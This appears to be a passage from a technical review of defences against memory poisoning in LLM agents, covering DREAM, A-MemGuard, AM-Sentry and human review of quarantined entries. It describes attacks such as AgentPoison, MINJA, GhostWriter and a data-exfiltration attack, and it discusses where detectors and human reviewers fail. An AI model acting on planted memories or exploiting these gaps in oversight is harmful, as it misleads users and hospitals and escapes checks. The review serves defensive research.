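| Setting | No suspicion, 1 cycle | No suspicion, 10 cycles | Full suspicion, 1 cycle | Full suspicion, 5 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration (λ₀ = 0.1, k = 5) | 90% | 37% | 55% | 5% |
| Hospital agent (λ₀ = 0.4, k = 10) | 67% | 1.8% | 1.2% | about 0% |
| Question answering (λ₀ = 0.2, k = 15) | 82% | 14% | 4.1% | about 0% |

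Each experimental run lasted ten cycles. Under the rule as printed, an honest hospital record that nobody used would lose about 98% of its weight in a single run.

Suspicion of a newly flagged entry builds gradually. If the entry's score is 0.2 below the mean in every cycle, s takes five cycles to reach 1. With the illustrative settings, the entry would then have 22% of its weight left, compared with 5% if s had been 1 from the start.

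A rarely used record, such as a drug allergy, could fade in the same way even if nothing about it is suspicious. At 37% of its weight, an allergy record with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.33, behind a less relevant entry with a similarity of 0.4 and full weight. The settings also include a "cold archive threshold" of 0.10, which the paper doesn't explain. If DREAM archives entries below that weight, it would archive an unused record after six cycles under the hospital settings.

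In the researchers' own plot, by contrast, honest entries stay close to full weight through repeated cycles, while poisoned ones fall almost to zero within a few. Under the printed rule, this can happen only if the honest entries already have protection. The paper doesn't give the starting value of c, but a value between 0.5 and 1 for every entry would fit the plot, because unflagged entries would recover and flagged ones would decay.

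### How an entry earns protection

The protection score c changes only when the agent retrieves the entry. It is a moving average:

new c = δ × old c + (1 − δ) × share × success,

where success runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the task went. The share divides the credit among the retrieved entries, with more going to those that ranked higher. The shares for one task add up to 1.

This makes it hard for an entry to stay protected. If the agent retrieves four equally relevant entries, each gets a share of 0.25, so c moves towards 0.25 even when every task succeeds. Suppose c starts at 0.6 and δ is 0.9. After four successful tasks, c has fallen to 0.48 and the entry is no longer protected. Multiplying each share by the number of retrieved entries, and capping the result at 1, would avoid this.

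At most one entry per task can receive more than half the credit, and whether any does depends on a temperature setting that the paper doesn't report. If the top entry scores 0.9 and three others score 0.8, the top entry gets 71% of the credit at a temperature of 0.05 but 27% at 1.

The researchers expect legitimate but unusual memories to regain trust "through repeated successful use". However, an entry that has lost most of its weight is seldom retrieved, so it has few chances to be used successfully.

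### Results against triggered poisoning

The researchers first tested DREAM against AgentPoison, an attack whose entries target requests that contain a trigger. They planted four such entries and tested on two sets of hospital records, eICU and MIMIC-III, and a set of general questions, StrategyQA. The table shows the results in percentages for the DPR retrieval method. Accuracy is measured on requests without the trigger.

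| Model and task | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, A-MemGuard | Attack success, DREAM | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, A-MemGuard | Accuracy, DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, eICU | 100.0 | 65.2 | 2.1 | 70.8 | 73.9 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, MIMIC-III | 100.0 | 12.1 | 0.0 | 54.5 | 53.9 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, questions | 60.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 47.0 | 61.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eICU | 62.5 | 11.8 | 3.7 | 45.8 | 71.1 | 75.0 |
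| Claude Haiku 4.5, MIMIC-III | 37.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 52.6 | 57.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, questions | 80.0 | 62.0 | 3.5 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 47.0 |

DREAM had the lowest attack success and the highest accuracy in every row, including against three simpler defences. It also kept the lowest attack success on eICU when the researchers planted up to 64 entries.

DREAM again held attack success to 2% or less on all three tasks when used with another retrieval method, REALM. Its accuracy advantage was less consistent. On general questions with GPT-5.4-mini, DREAM was 36.5% accurate, compared with 46.6% for A-MemGuard.

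DREAM's accuracy gains are too large to come from removing poison. In tests by Chen and colleagues, who introduced AgentPoison, the attack lowered accuracy on ordinary requests by an average of only 0.74%. DREAM raised accuracy by 8 to 35 points over the undefended agent. It may raise accuracy by promoting entries that worked well before, which would help even without an attack.

Differences between the test sets could also explain part of the gain. With Claude on eICU, the accuracy figures of 45.83% and 75.00% fit 11 and 18 correct answers out of 24, while DREAM's attack success of 3.74% fits 7 cases out of 187. If the accuracy tests had only 24 questions, the accuracy results are very uncertain.

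The choice of settings probably also makes DREAM look better than it is. The researchers tried many values of σ, λ₀, k and the recovery rate on eICU with GPT-5.4-mini, and the main result, 85.0% accuracy, comes from the most accurate combination. In the 30 other combinations that kept attack success below 4%, accuracy ranged from 65.8% to 81.8%, with a median of about 75%. This median is close to A-MemGuard's 73.9%, although DREAM still stopped far more attacks.

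### Results against MINJA

The next table gives the results for the same models and tasks against MINJA, which needs no trigger.

| Model and task | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, A-MemGuard | Attack success, DREAM | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, A-MemGuard | Accuracy, DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, eICU | 90.7 | 14.4 | 1.6 | 69.5 | 58.3 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, MIMIC-III | 63.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 42.4 | 49.1 |
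| GPT-5.4-mini, questions | 90.8 | 68.6 | 12.0 | 28.5 | 20.4 | 58.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eICU | 62.5 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 54.2 | 50.3 | 62.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MIMIC-III | 66.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 45.6 | 48.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, questions | 45.6 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 21.6 | 51.4 | 62.4 |

DREAM and A-MemGuard perform more similarly against MINJA than against AgentPoison. On MIMIC-III, both stopped every attack. On general questions, a language model that edited suspicious content out of memories stopped every attack with GPT-5.4-mini, and A-MemGuard did the same with Claude. DREAM let some attacks succeed with both models. Its clearest advantage over A-MemGuard is accuracy, which was higher in all six rows.

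### A team of agents with false information

The researchers also tested DREAM on a group of cooperating agents, using tasks from *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025). That dataset has 108 realistic tasks, each with a set of plausible but false arguments. A planning agent divides up the work, several agents exchange messages, and a final agent writes the answer. A language model scores the answer from 0 to 10 against a reference solution, and the task counts as a success if the score reaches a threshold.

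Li and colleagues planted the false arguments in one agent's instructions, in a tool or in a database that all the agents shared. Only the database resembles a poisoned memory store. Across the three methods, task success fell from 87.47% to 67.70%.

In the DREAM study, the agents succeeded in 70.69% of tasks with no defence, 89.90% with A-MemGuard and 92.96% with DREAM. ARGUS, the defence that Li and colleagues built for these tasks, reached 87.50%.

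The three-point gap between DREAM and A-MemGuard could easily be chance. The number of tasks may also have differed between methods, since 92.96% fits 66 successes out of 71 and 70.69% fits 41 out of 58. When Wei and colleagues ran A-MemGuard on tasks from the same dataset, it scored 95.0%, against 80.0% for undefended agents. The two studies used different models, so neither defence has a clear lead in this setting.

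### Why DREAM is faster than A-MemGuard

DREAM's cycles consist of arithmetic on embeddings and can run while the agent is idle, so DREAM avoids the extra model calls that A-MemGuard makes on every request. On a batch of ten requests, DREAM took 178 seconds and used 46,484 tokens, while A-MemGuard took about 380 seconds and used 74,666 tokens. DREAM was therefore 2.13 times as fast and used 37.7% fewer tokens. A-MemGuard used about 7,500 tokens per request, which is close to the figure from Wei and colleagues.

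The advantage over other defences was smaller. DREAM was 17% faster than the language model that edited memories. The paper gives no figures for an agent without a defence, so we can't tell how much DREAM adds.

The comparison may also leave out the work of judging whether each task succeeded, which in a hospital would take staff time or at least one extra model call per task.

### What the noise test can detect

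DREAM's success against MINJA is surprising, because earlier studies found little in the embeddings of such entries that a detector could use. Wei and colleagues compared honest and malicious records from web-browsing agents and found that both were very similar to the requests, with similarity scores peaking near 0.95. The two became easier to tell apart only after a model had turned each record into a chain of reasoning, which DREAM does not do.

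MINJA's entries don't seem unusually sensitive to noise either. When Dong and colleagues added random noise with σ = 0.01 to the embeddings during retrieval in an online shopping agent, the attack's success rate fell only from 97.8% to 95.6%. DREAM uses noise at least five times as strong, but more noise doesn't by itself separate good entries from bad ones.

The noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so its effect on x depends only on the length of the embedding. If all embeddings have the same length, x has the same probability distribution for honest and poisoned entries. With 768 components, a length of 1 and σ = 0.05, x averages about 0.59 and typically varies by about 0.02 between draws. With σ = 0.30, the value used for general questions, x averages 0.12, so the noisy copy is barely similar to the original.

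The term g adds no information, because it is a function of x that always rises and falls with it. Any cut-off on g is equivalent to a cut-off on x. The paper reports that honest and poisoned entries overlap heavily on x but are much better separated on g, which is inconsistent with the printed formulas.

Only p uses anything else about the entry, namely its similarity to the average embedding m. Since the noise is almost unrelated to m, cos(ẽ, m) is about x times cos(e, m), and

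p ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−x × (1 − cos(e, m)) / 0.05)).

With x at 0.59, an entry whose similarity to the average is 0.5 has a p of almost 1. At a similarity of 0.9, p falls to 0.76. DREAM therefore gives the lowest scores to the most typical entries, those closest to the centre of the store, whereas an ordinary outlier test would give them to the least typical. AgentPoison's entries form a tight group away from the legitimate ones, so in a large store this term should make them look safe.

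In a small store, the planted entries may shift the centre. Suppose a store has four planted entries with nearly identical embeddings, and the honest entries have a similarity of 0.5 to one another and 0.3 to the planted ones. The planted entries are then closer to the centre and get the lower score unless there are at least 12 honest entries. The DREAM paper doesn't report the size of its stores. Chen and colleagues expanded the hospital agent's memory from four entries to about 700 because almost every attack they compared succeeded easily on the smaller one.

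Embedding length could also explain why the noise test works. If the system doesn't scale its embeddings to a common length, the same noise disturbs short ones more than long ones, and poisoned entries might be shorter. The paper reports no lengths and doesn't mention scaling, so this is a guess.

### Results with parts removed

The researchers repeated the AgentPoison test on eICU with different combinations of the three terms.

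| Terms in the score | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| x, p and g | 2.1% | 85.0% |
| x and g | 2.7% | 77.5% |
| p and g | 2.1% | 65.8% |
| x and p | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| p only | 2.1% | 74.9% |
| x only | 3.7% | 75.4% |
| g only | 4.3% | 73.8% |

The distance from the centre seems to do little to stop attacks, since leaving out p raised attack success by only half a point. Other results are harder to explain. Leaving out g made the defence fail, but leaving out both g and x made it work again. Using x alone was nearly as effective as using the full score, although x carries no information about embeddings of equal length.

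With k = 0, suspicion no longer speeds up decay, yet attack success on eICU stayed at 2.1%, though accuracy fell to 65.8%. The basic decay of unprotected entries may therefore be enough to suppress the poison, which has no record of success when it enters the store. If so, DREAM works mainly by letting every entry fade unless it has proved useful.

That can't be the whole explanation, because attack success was 99.5% when the researchers switched off the noise. The defence also failed at decay rates of 0.7 and 0.8 but worked at 0.6 and 0.9. Nothing in the rule would cause this pattern, so chance or a difference between the code and the printed formulas may have affected the results.

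The question-answering test has a similar problem. When λ₀ is zero, no entry can lose weight, so DREAM can't suppress anything. Yet attack success was 0%, compared with 60% for the undefended agent. Something other than forgetting must have stopped the attack in that run, and it may also have contributed to the other low figures for this task.

When the researchers removed p or x, the rate at which the question-answering agent adopted the attacker's plan rose to 100%. As Chen and colleagues define it, this rate counts only requests that retrieved poisoned entries, which were about 0.5% of requests or fewer. The whole attack succeeded in only 1.6% of requests. The researchers conclude that small leaks grow into complete failures, but a simpler explanation for the 100% figure is that it leaves out every request that retrieved no poisoned entries.

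### False alarms in a clean store

DREAM compares each entry with the rest of the store, so it will usually flag some entries even when none is poisoned. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 21% of them are more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. In a clean store of 10,000 entries, that is about 2,100 flags per cycle.

Many of these flags would do little harm. If random noise causes an entry to be flagged, its suspicion rises slightly and then halves in the next cycle that clears it. An entry with a consistently low score is at greater risk because its suspicion builds up. Given the form of p, this is most likely to affect typical entries, such as routine notes that all record where a patient's chart is.

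A fixed threshold, calibrated on a store known to be clean, would limit these repeated false alarms. The paper reports no test of DREAM on a clean store. It measures accuracy on ordinary requests, but always with planted entries in the store, and those requests may never depend on the records that have faded.

### When a bad entry earns protection

Good results can also protect a false entry that rarely does harm. Suppose the note about file 141 is the top result whenever staff ask where a chart is, but misleads the agent in only 5% of those requests. If the note receives 71% of the credit each time, c approaches 0.71 × 0.95, or about 0.67. That is well above the 0.5 needed for protection, even if the evaluator catches every error.

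The note then regains any weight it has lost. With the hospital settings, a protected entry recovers 60% of its missing weight each cycle, so its weight can rise from 10% to 64% in one cycle and to 86% in two. The outlier test is unlikely to prevent this, because the false note's embedding is almost the same as a correct note's.

Suspicion can still override protection if the test flags an entry. With the hospital settings, full suspicion and c at 0.67, the entry keeps about 23% of its weight after one cycle. A useful, honest entry would lose weight in the same way if DREAM flagged it repeatedly.

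The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the test worked could try to make poisoned entries pass it. They consider this difficult because current attacks assume no knowledge of the defence, but that is weak protection now that the method is published.

Because DREAM keeps faded entries, a hospital could restore a legitimate one by resetting its weight. Staff would first have to notice that it had faded, and DREAM does not alert them. If the hospital regularly listed entries that had lost most of their weight, a records clerk could check the important ones, such as allergies, against the patients' charts.

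## What defences cost when nobody attacks: a test on ordinary conversations

Almost every entry that a defence checks is legitimate, so even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one entry in 10,000 is bad, and a detector catches 90% of bad entries and wrongly flags 0.4% of legitimate ones. Among 10,000 entries, it flags on average 0.9 bad ones and 40 legitimate ones, so only about 2% of its flags are correct.

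If b is the share of entries that are bad, d the share of bad entries that the detector catches and f its false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

Raising the detection rate d from 90% to 100% increases the share of flags that are right only from 2.2% to 2.4%. Keeping d at 90% and lowering the false alarm rate f from 0.4% to 0.01% increases it to 47%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems, and concluded that the false alarm rate limits such software. The table shows the share of flags that are right when d is 90%.

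| False positive rate | 1 bad entry in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 47% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.4% | 2.2% | 18% | 69% |
| 4.3% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 17% |

The bottom row is realistic for a filter that checks entries as they are stored. The three filters in *MemMorph* rejected between 3.9% and 4.7% of 300 honest records, after the researchers set a limit of 5%. MEMSAD's reported rate of 0% on synthetic entries would solve the problem if it held in real use. Nobody knows which column applies to a given store, and the share of bad entries can jump once an attack starts.

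The rate of 0.4% comes from Bhowmik, who measured what four defences do to ordinary conversations that contain no attack.

### How the test worked

Bhowmik used five long conversations from LoCoMo and kept only the first 150 turns of each to save money. This left 266 of the 999 questions with all their evidence, and a cap of 75 questions per conversation reduced that to 255. The agent should be able to answer 200 of these and should decline to answer the other 55, which are trick questions.

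The agent read each conversation turn by turn and saved entries with Mem0. It then answered each question with the ten most similar entries in its context. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the entries, answered the questions and made the decisions for the two defences that need a model. Bhowmik ran the agent three times with no defence, with each defence alone and with all four together. The defences were simple versions of published ideas:

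- Sanitisation compares each turn with eight patterns typical of attacks, and blocks any match before storage.
- Provenance checking blocks turns that don't come from the user. LoCoMo doesn't record where turns come from, so this defence could never block anything here.
- Anomaly detection asks the model whether each turn looks suspicious, also before storage.
- The filter at retrieval asks the model whether to trust or drop each retrieved entry. The model sees one entry at a time, without the question or the turn that the entry came from, and the prompt warns that some entries may be planted.

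The false quarantine rate is Bhowmik's term for the share of decisions that block a turn or drop an entry. Nobody had planted anything, so every block or drop was a false alarm. The token overheads in the table come from an earlier version of the study, which used the same number of turns and questions.

| Defence | Decisions in three runs | False quarantine rate | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
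| Sanitisation | 2,250 turns | 0% | 0% |
| Provenance checking | 2,250 turns | 0% | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | 2,250 turns | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Filter at retrieval | 7,650 entries | 2.2% | 2.7% |

Anomaly detection blocked nine turns across three runs of the same 750 turns, a rate of 0.4%. The nine blocked turns could be as few as three different turns, so the rate is a rough estimate.

The filter dropped 2.2% of the entries it checked. It checked ten per question, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one entry. If the drops were independent, the share would have been 1 − 0.978^10, or 20%. It was lower because some questions lost several entries. Bhowmik examined 50 of the drops by hand and found a reason in the entry's content for only two.

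Running all four defences together added 4.1% to the agent's token use. The increase is small partly because the undefended agent already used 24.6 million tokens for 2,250 turns and 765 answers, an average of more than 8,000 per turn or answer. The filter's ten short checks used about 870 tokens per question, which would be a much larger share for an agent whose memory system used fewer tokens. A-MemGuard, by comparison, more than doubled a hospital agent's token use.

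### Why accuracy did not reveal the withheld entries

Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy from any of the defences. The 95% confidence intervals were ±2.4 to ±4.6 points, so a loss of a point or two could have gone unnoticed.

The filter could easily have caused a loss of that size. It removed about 0.22 entries per question. If one removal in ten turned a right answer into a wrong one, accuracy would fall by about 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

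Most drops probably had less effect than that. The agent retrieves ten entries for every question, even when it needs fewer. In the earlier version's audit, 31 of 50 dropped entries were irrelevant to the question and 17 were relevant. Even a relevant entry may repeat information in another entry, so the agent can answer correctly without it.

A filter has less room for error when a fact appears in only one entry. If a hospital agent's filter withheld one patient's allergy record every time someone asked about medication, the agent could still answer hundreds of routine questions correctly, and its average accuracy would hardly change. Bhowmik therefore recommends reporting how often a defence withholds entries, as well as accuracy, token overhead and attack success.

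### How one blocked turn changes the rest of the store

Blocking a turn before it is stored can change unrelated memory entries. Mem0 compares each new fact with those already in the store, removes duplicates and resolves contradictions (Das, Beurer-Kellner et al., *Trojan Hippo Bench*, 2026). If a defence blocks turn 40, the model works from different material when it processes turn 41. It may word an entry differently or merge it with another, which changes the comparison at turn 42 and can affect later turns in the same way.

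Even a change of date can make stores built from the same conversation diverge, because Mem0 includes the current date in the prompt that extracts facts. When Bhowmik built two stores from the same conversation on different days, they agreed on at most 47 of the 150 turns. Stores built on the same day agreed on at least the first 53, and most agreed on 144 or more. Bhowmik therefore fixed the date for all rebuilt stores.

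A change in accuracy after a block may therefore come from the missing information or from chance differences in everything stored afterwards. Sanitisation and provenance checking blocked nothing, yet accuracy on a single conversation still differed from the undefended agent's by up to nine points. A developer who tested a defence once on one conversation could easily mistake a difference of that size for a loss of accuracy caused by the defence.

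### A cost that came mostly from the wrong model

The earlier version of the study reported that the filter dropped 9.9% of the entries it judged, affected 45% of questions and lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later discovered that GPT-4o-mini, not Gemini, had made the decisions for both model-based defences. GPT-4o-mini had also answered the questions whenever the filter was on, while Gemini answered them for the undefended agent. The comparison therefore mixed the effect of the filter with the effect of changing the answering model. The mistake had caused no failed calls or implausible numbers.

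To separate the effect of the model from that of the filter, Bhowmik had GPT-4o-mini answer the questions without the filter, using the undefended agent's stores. In one of the conversations, average accuracy was 63% with Gemini and no filter, 54% with GPT-4o-mini and no filter, and 51% with GPT-4o-mini and the filter. The change of model accounted for about nine of the 12 points lost in that conversation, and for most of the reported loss across the study. The current code checks which model handles each call and stops the run if it is the wrong one.

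The false alarm rates also changed. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter dropped more than four times as many entries as with Gemini, but anomaly detection blocked none of the 2,250 turns. Bhowmik rebuilt the stores between versions, so the model may not explain the whole difference. Still, a hospital that replaces the model behind a filter should measure its false alarm rate again.

### Costs and protection in other tests

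Bhowmik didn't test any attacks, so we can't tell from the study whether the defences' benefits justify even the small losses they caused. It also didn't cover time decay or quarantine triggered by failures. Five short stretches of conversation would be a weak test of either, because the losses they cause build up as entries age or collect bad results. Huang's test of forgetting by age, for example, found a far larger loss than any Bhowmik measured.

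The July 2026 study of GhostWriter, an attack that sends agents false facts by email and calendar invitation, also measured both protection and usefulness. Its defence, AM-Sentry, has a screen for what the agent retrieves and a policy, in three versions, for what it may save. In the mildest version, a model judges only whether an entry would be useful, and about 97% of the false facts got through with GPT-5.4-mini. In the strictest, a model scores each entry on seven points, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour, whether its source is trustworthy and whether it contradicts other entries. A second model then looks for signs that the entry has manipulated the first.

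| Measure | No defence | Strictest policy, three larger models | Strictest policy, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts stored | 98% (all models) | 15% | 77% |
| Attacks that changed behaviour, with the retrieval screen added | 60% (all models, no screen) | under 12% | 20% |

To measure usefulness, the researchers gave each agent a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, then tested whether it could recall facts and carry out tasks, including some that depended on a change, such as a rescheduled meeting. With A-MEM, either the strictest policy or the screen lowered the answer score by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for most models. The agent chose the right tool about as often as before. Llama lost more because it blocked honest entries indiscriminately. ExpeL, another memory system, tended to get worse as the policy became stricter.

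The screen does little harm to ordinary conversations relative to the protection it gives, at least with a capable model. This is possibly in part because it receives the user's request and, with the stricter policies, a label for each entry's source. Bhowmik suggests giving the filter similar context but didn't test it. The GhostWriter results are less reassuring about rare facts, since a week of 32 events contains few of them. The attackers in the test also didn't know about the defence.

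An average score can also hide a task that no longer works at all. Das and colleagues tested four defences on an email assistant against an attack that plants text in memory and later makes the agent send private information to an outsider. They measured usefulness without an attack on seven kinds of task, such as recalling a fact from an earlier session or replying to an email with remembered details. For each defence they report the ordinary average and the harmonic mean,

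7 / (1/u₁ + 1/u₂ + … + 1/u₇),

where u₁ to u₇ are the success rates on the seven kinds of task. If one rate falls to zero, so does the harmonic mean. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory that retrieves passages from past conversations.

| Defence | Attack success | Average usefulness | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | 70% |
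| Save nothing in sessions that read email | 5% | 71% | 0% |
| Limit entries to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | 88% |
| Block sending once untrusted content is in use | 0% | 71% | 0% |

At least one kind of task failed every time, so the 71% average does not reflect a small, even decline across all tasks. For example, with the last defence, the assistant can't read an email and then reply to it unless someone steps in. Saving only the user's messages and limiting the length of entries have the same average, but the first does much more damage to the tasks it affects. Which defence disrupts the user less depends on which tasks they do most.

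A test with only one kind of task can therefore make a defence seem to do almost no harm to ordinary use. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) checked whether two sets of defensive instructions stopped six models from saving what users had asked them to remember. In 840 attempts, every model saved something at least 98.6% of the time. The requests were direct and had no document attached, which makes them the easiest legitimate requests to recognise. *MemLineage* (2026), a defence that checks where an entry came from before the agent acts on it, blocked no legitimate action in its tests. Those tests followed fixed scripts with predictable results, so they show that the rule works as designed but don't estimate a false positive rate for everyday use.

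### Who reviews quarantined entries

Quarantine is meant to make false alarms reversible, but someone has to restore the wrongly quarantined memories. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that people need to see, correct and delete what an agent remembers about them. Users are the best judges of their own preferences, but they are less help with shared facts. For example, a nurse can't tell whether patient 114's chart is in file 141 without looking it up, so a hospital would need a records clerk with access to the charts to check such memories.

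*memorywire* describes how such a review could work. The system sends a proposed change to a named reviewer before it takes effect, with a comparison of the new and existing content, and records who decided and when. The review covers saving, deleting and merging entries, but not retrieval, which the system only logs. Nobody would therefore review the entries a filter like Bhowmik's drops unless the hospital added a separate step.

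Suppose the hospital's agents save 10,000 entries a week, one of them bad, and the clerk needs five minutes to check each flagged entry. With a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.4%, the clerk has about 41 entries to check each week, which takes three and a half hours. If the false positive rate is 4.3%, there are about 431, which take 36 hours. If the clerk has time for only 100 of those a week, the backlog grows by about 331 a week and passes 3,000 after ten weeks.

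*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the same problem in computer security, uses the term "uninvestigated rate" for the share of alerts that get no decision. In this example, the rate is 77%. The hospital could release entries automatically after a deadline, but that would also release the bad ones. It would be safer to check allergies and other critical records first and let routine notes wait.

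Long queues can also make reviewers less careful. The survey says that accuracy falls over a shift, and lists the low share of real attacks as a main cause of alert fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) covers a similar task, in which people approve or reject commands before a coding agent runs them. Users approved 97% of these requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

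Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with automatic checks, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A clerk who compares each entry with a chart should do better than the testers. But if the clerk recognised only 13.6% of the bad entries the detector caught and restored the rest, the detector and clerk together would keep out 12% of bad entries (0.9 × 0.136), compared with 90% for the detector alone.

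People seem to check some requests more carefully than others. For example, users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents. A clerk might likewise do better reviewing one summary of all the flagged entries about a patient, shown beside the chart, than approving each entry separately.

Automation can reduce the workload, but it can also make careless decisions permanent. *memorywire* has an optional feature that approves a type of change automatically after a reviewer has made the same decision a set number of times. If a reviewer approves 97% of requests out of habit, the chance of five approvals in a row is 86%, so the system would soon approve those changes without review. *MemGuard* has no human reviewer and uses repeated automatic checks to decide which records stay in use. This avoids a queue, but a legitimate record can drop out of use without anyone deciding that it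 should.

A hospital that can't check every flag could check a random sample, as Bhowmik did. With two justified drops out of 50, the true share of justified drops is probably between 0.5% and 13.7% (95% interval). At five minutes each, a clerk could check 50 entries in just over four hours. That sample is large enough to detect a filter that withholds mostly honest entries and needs a different threshold.
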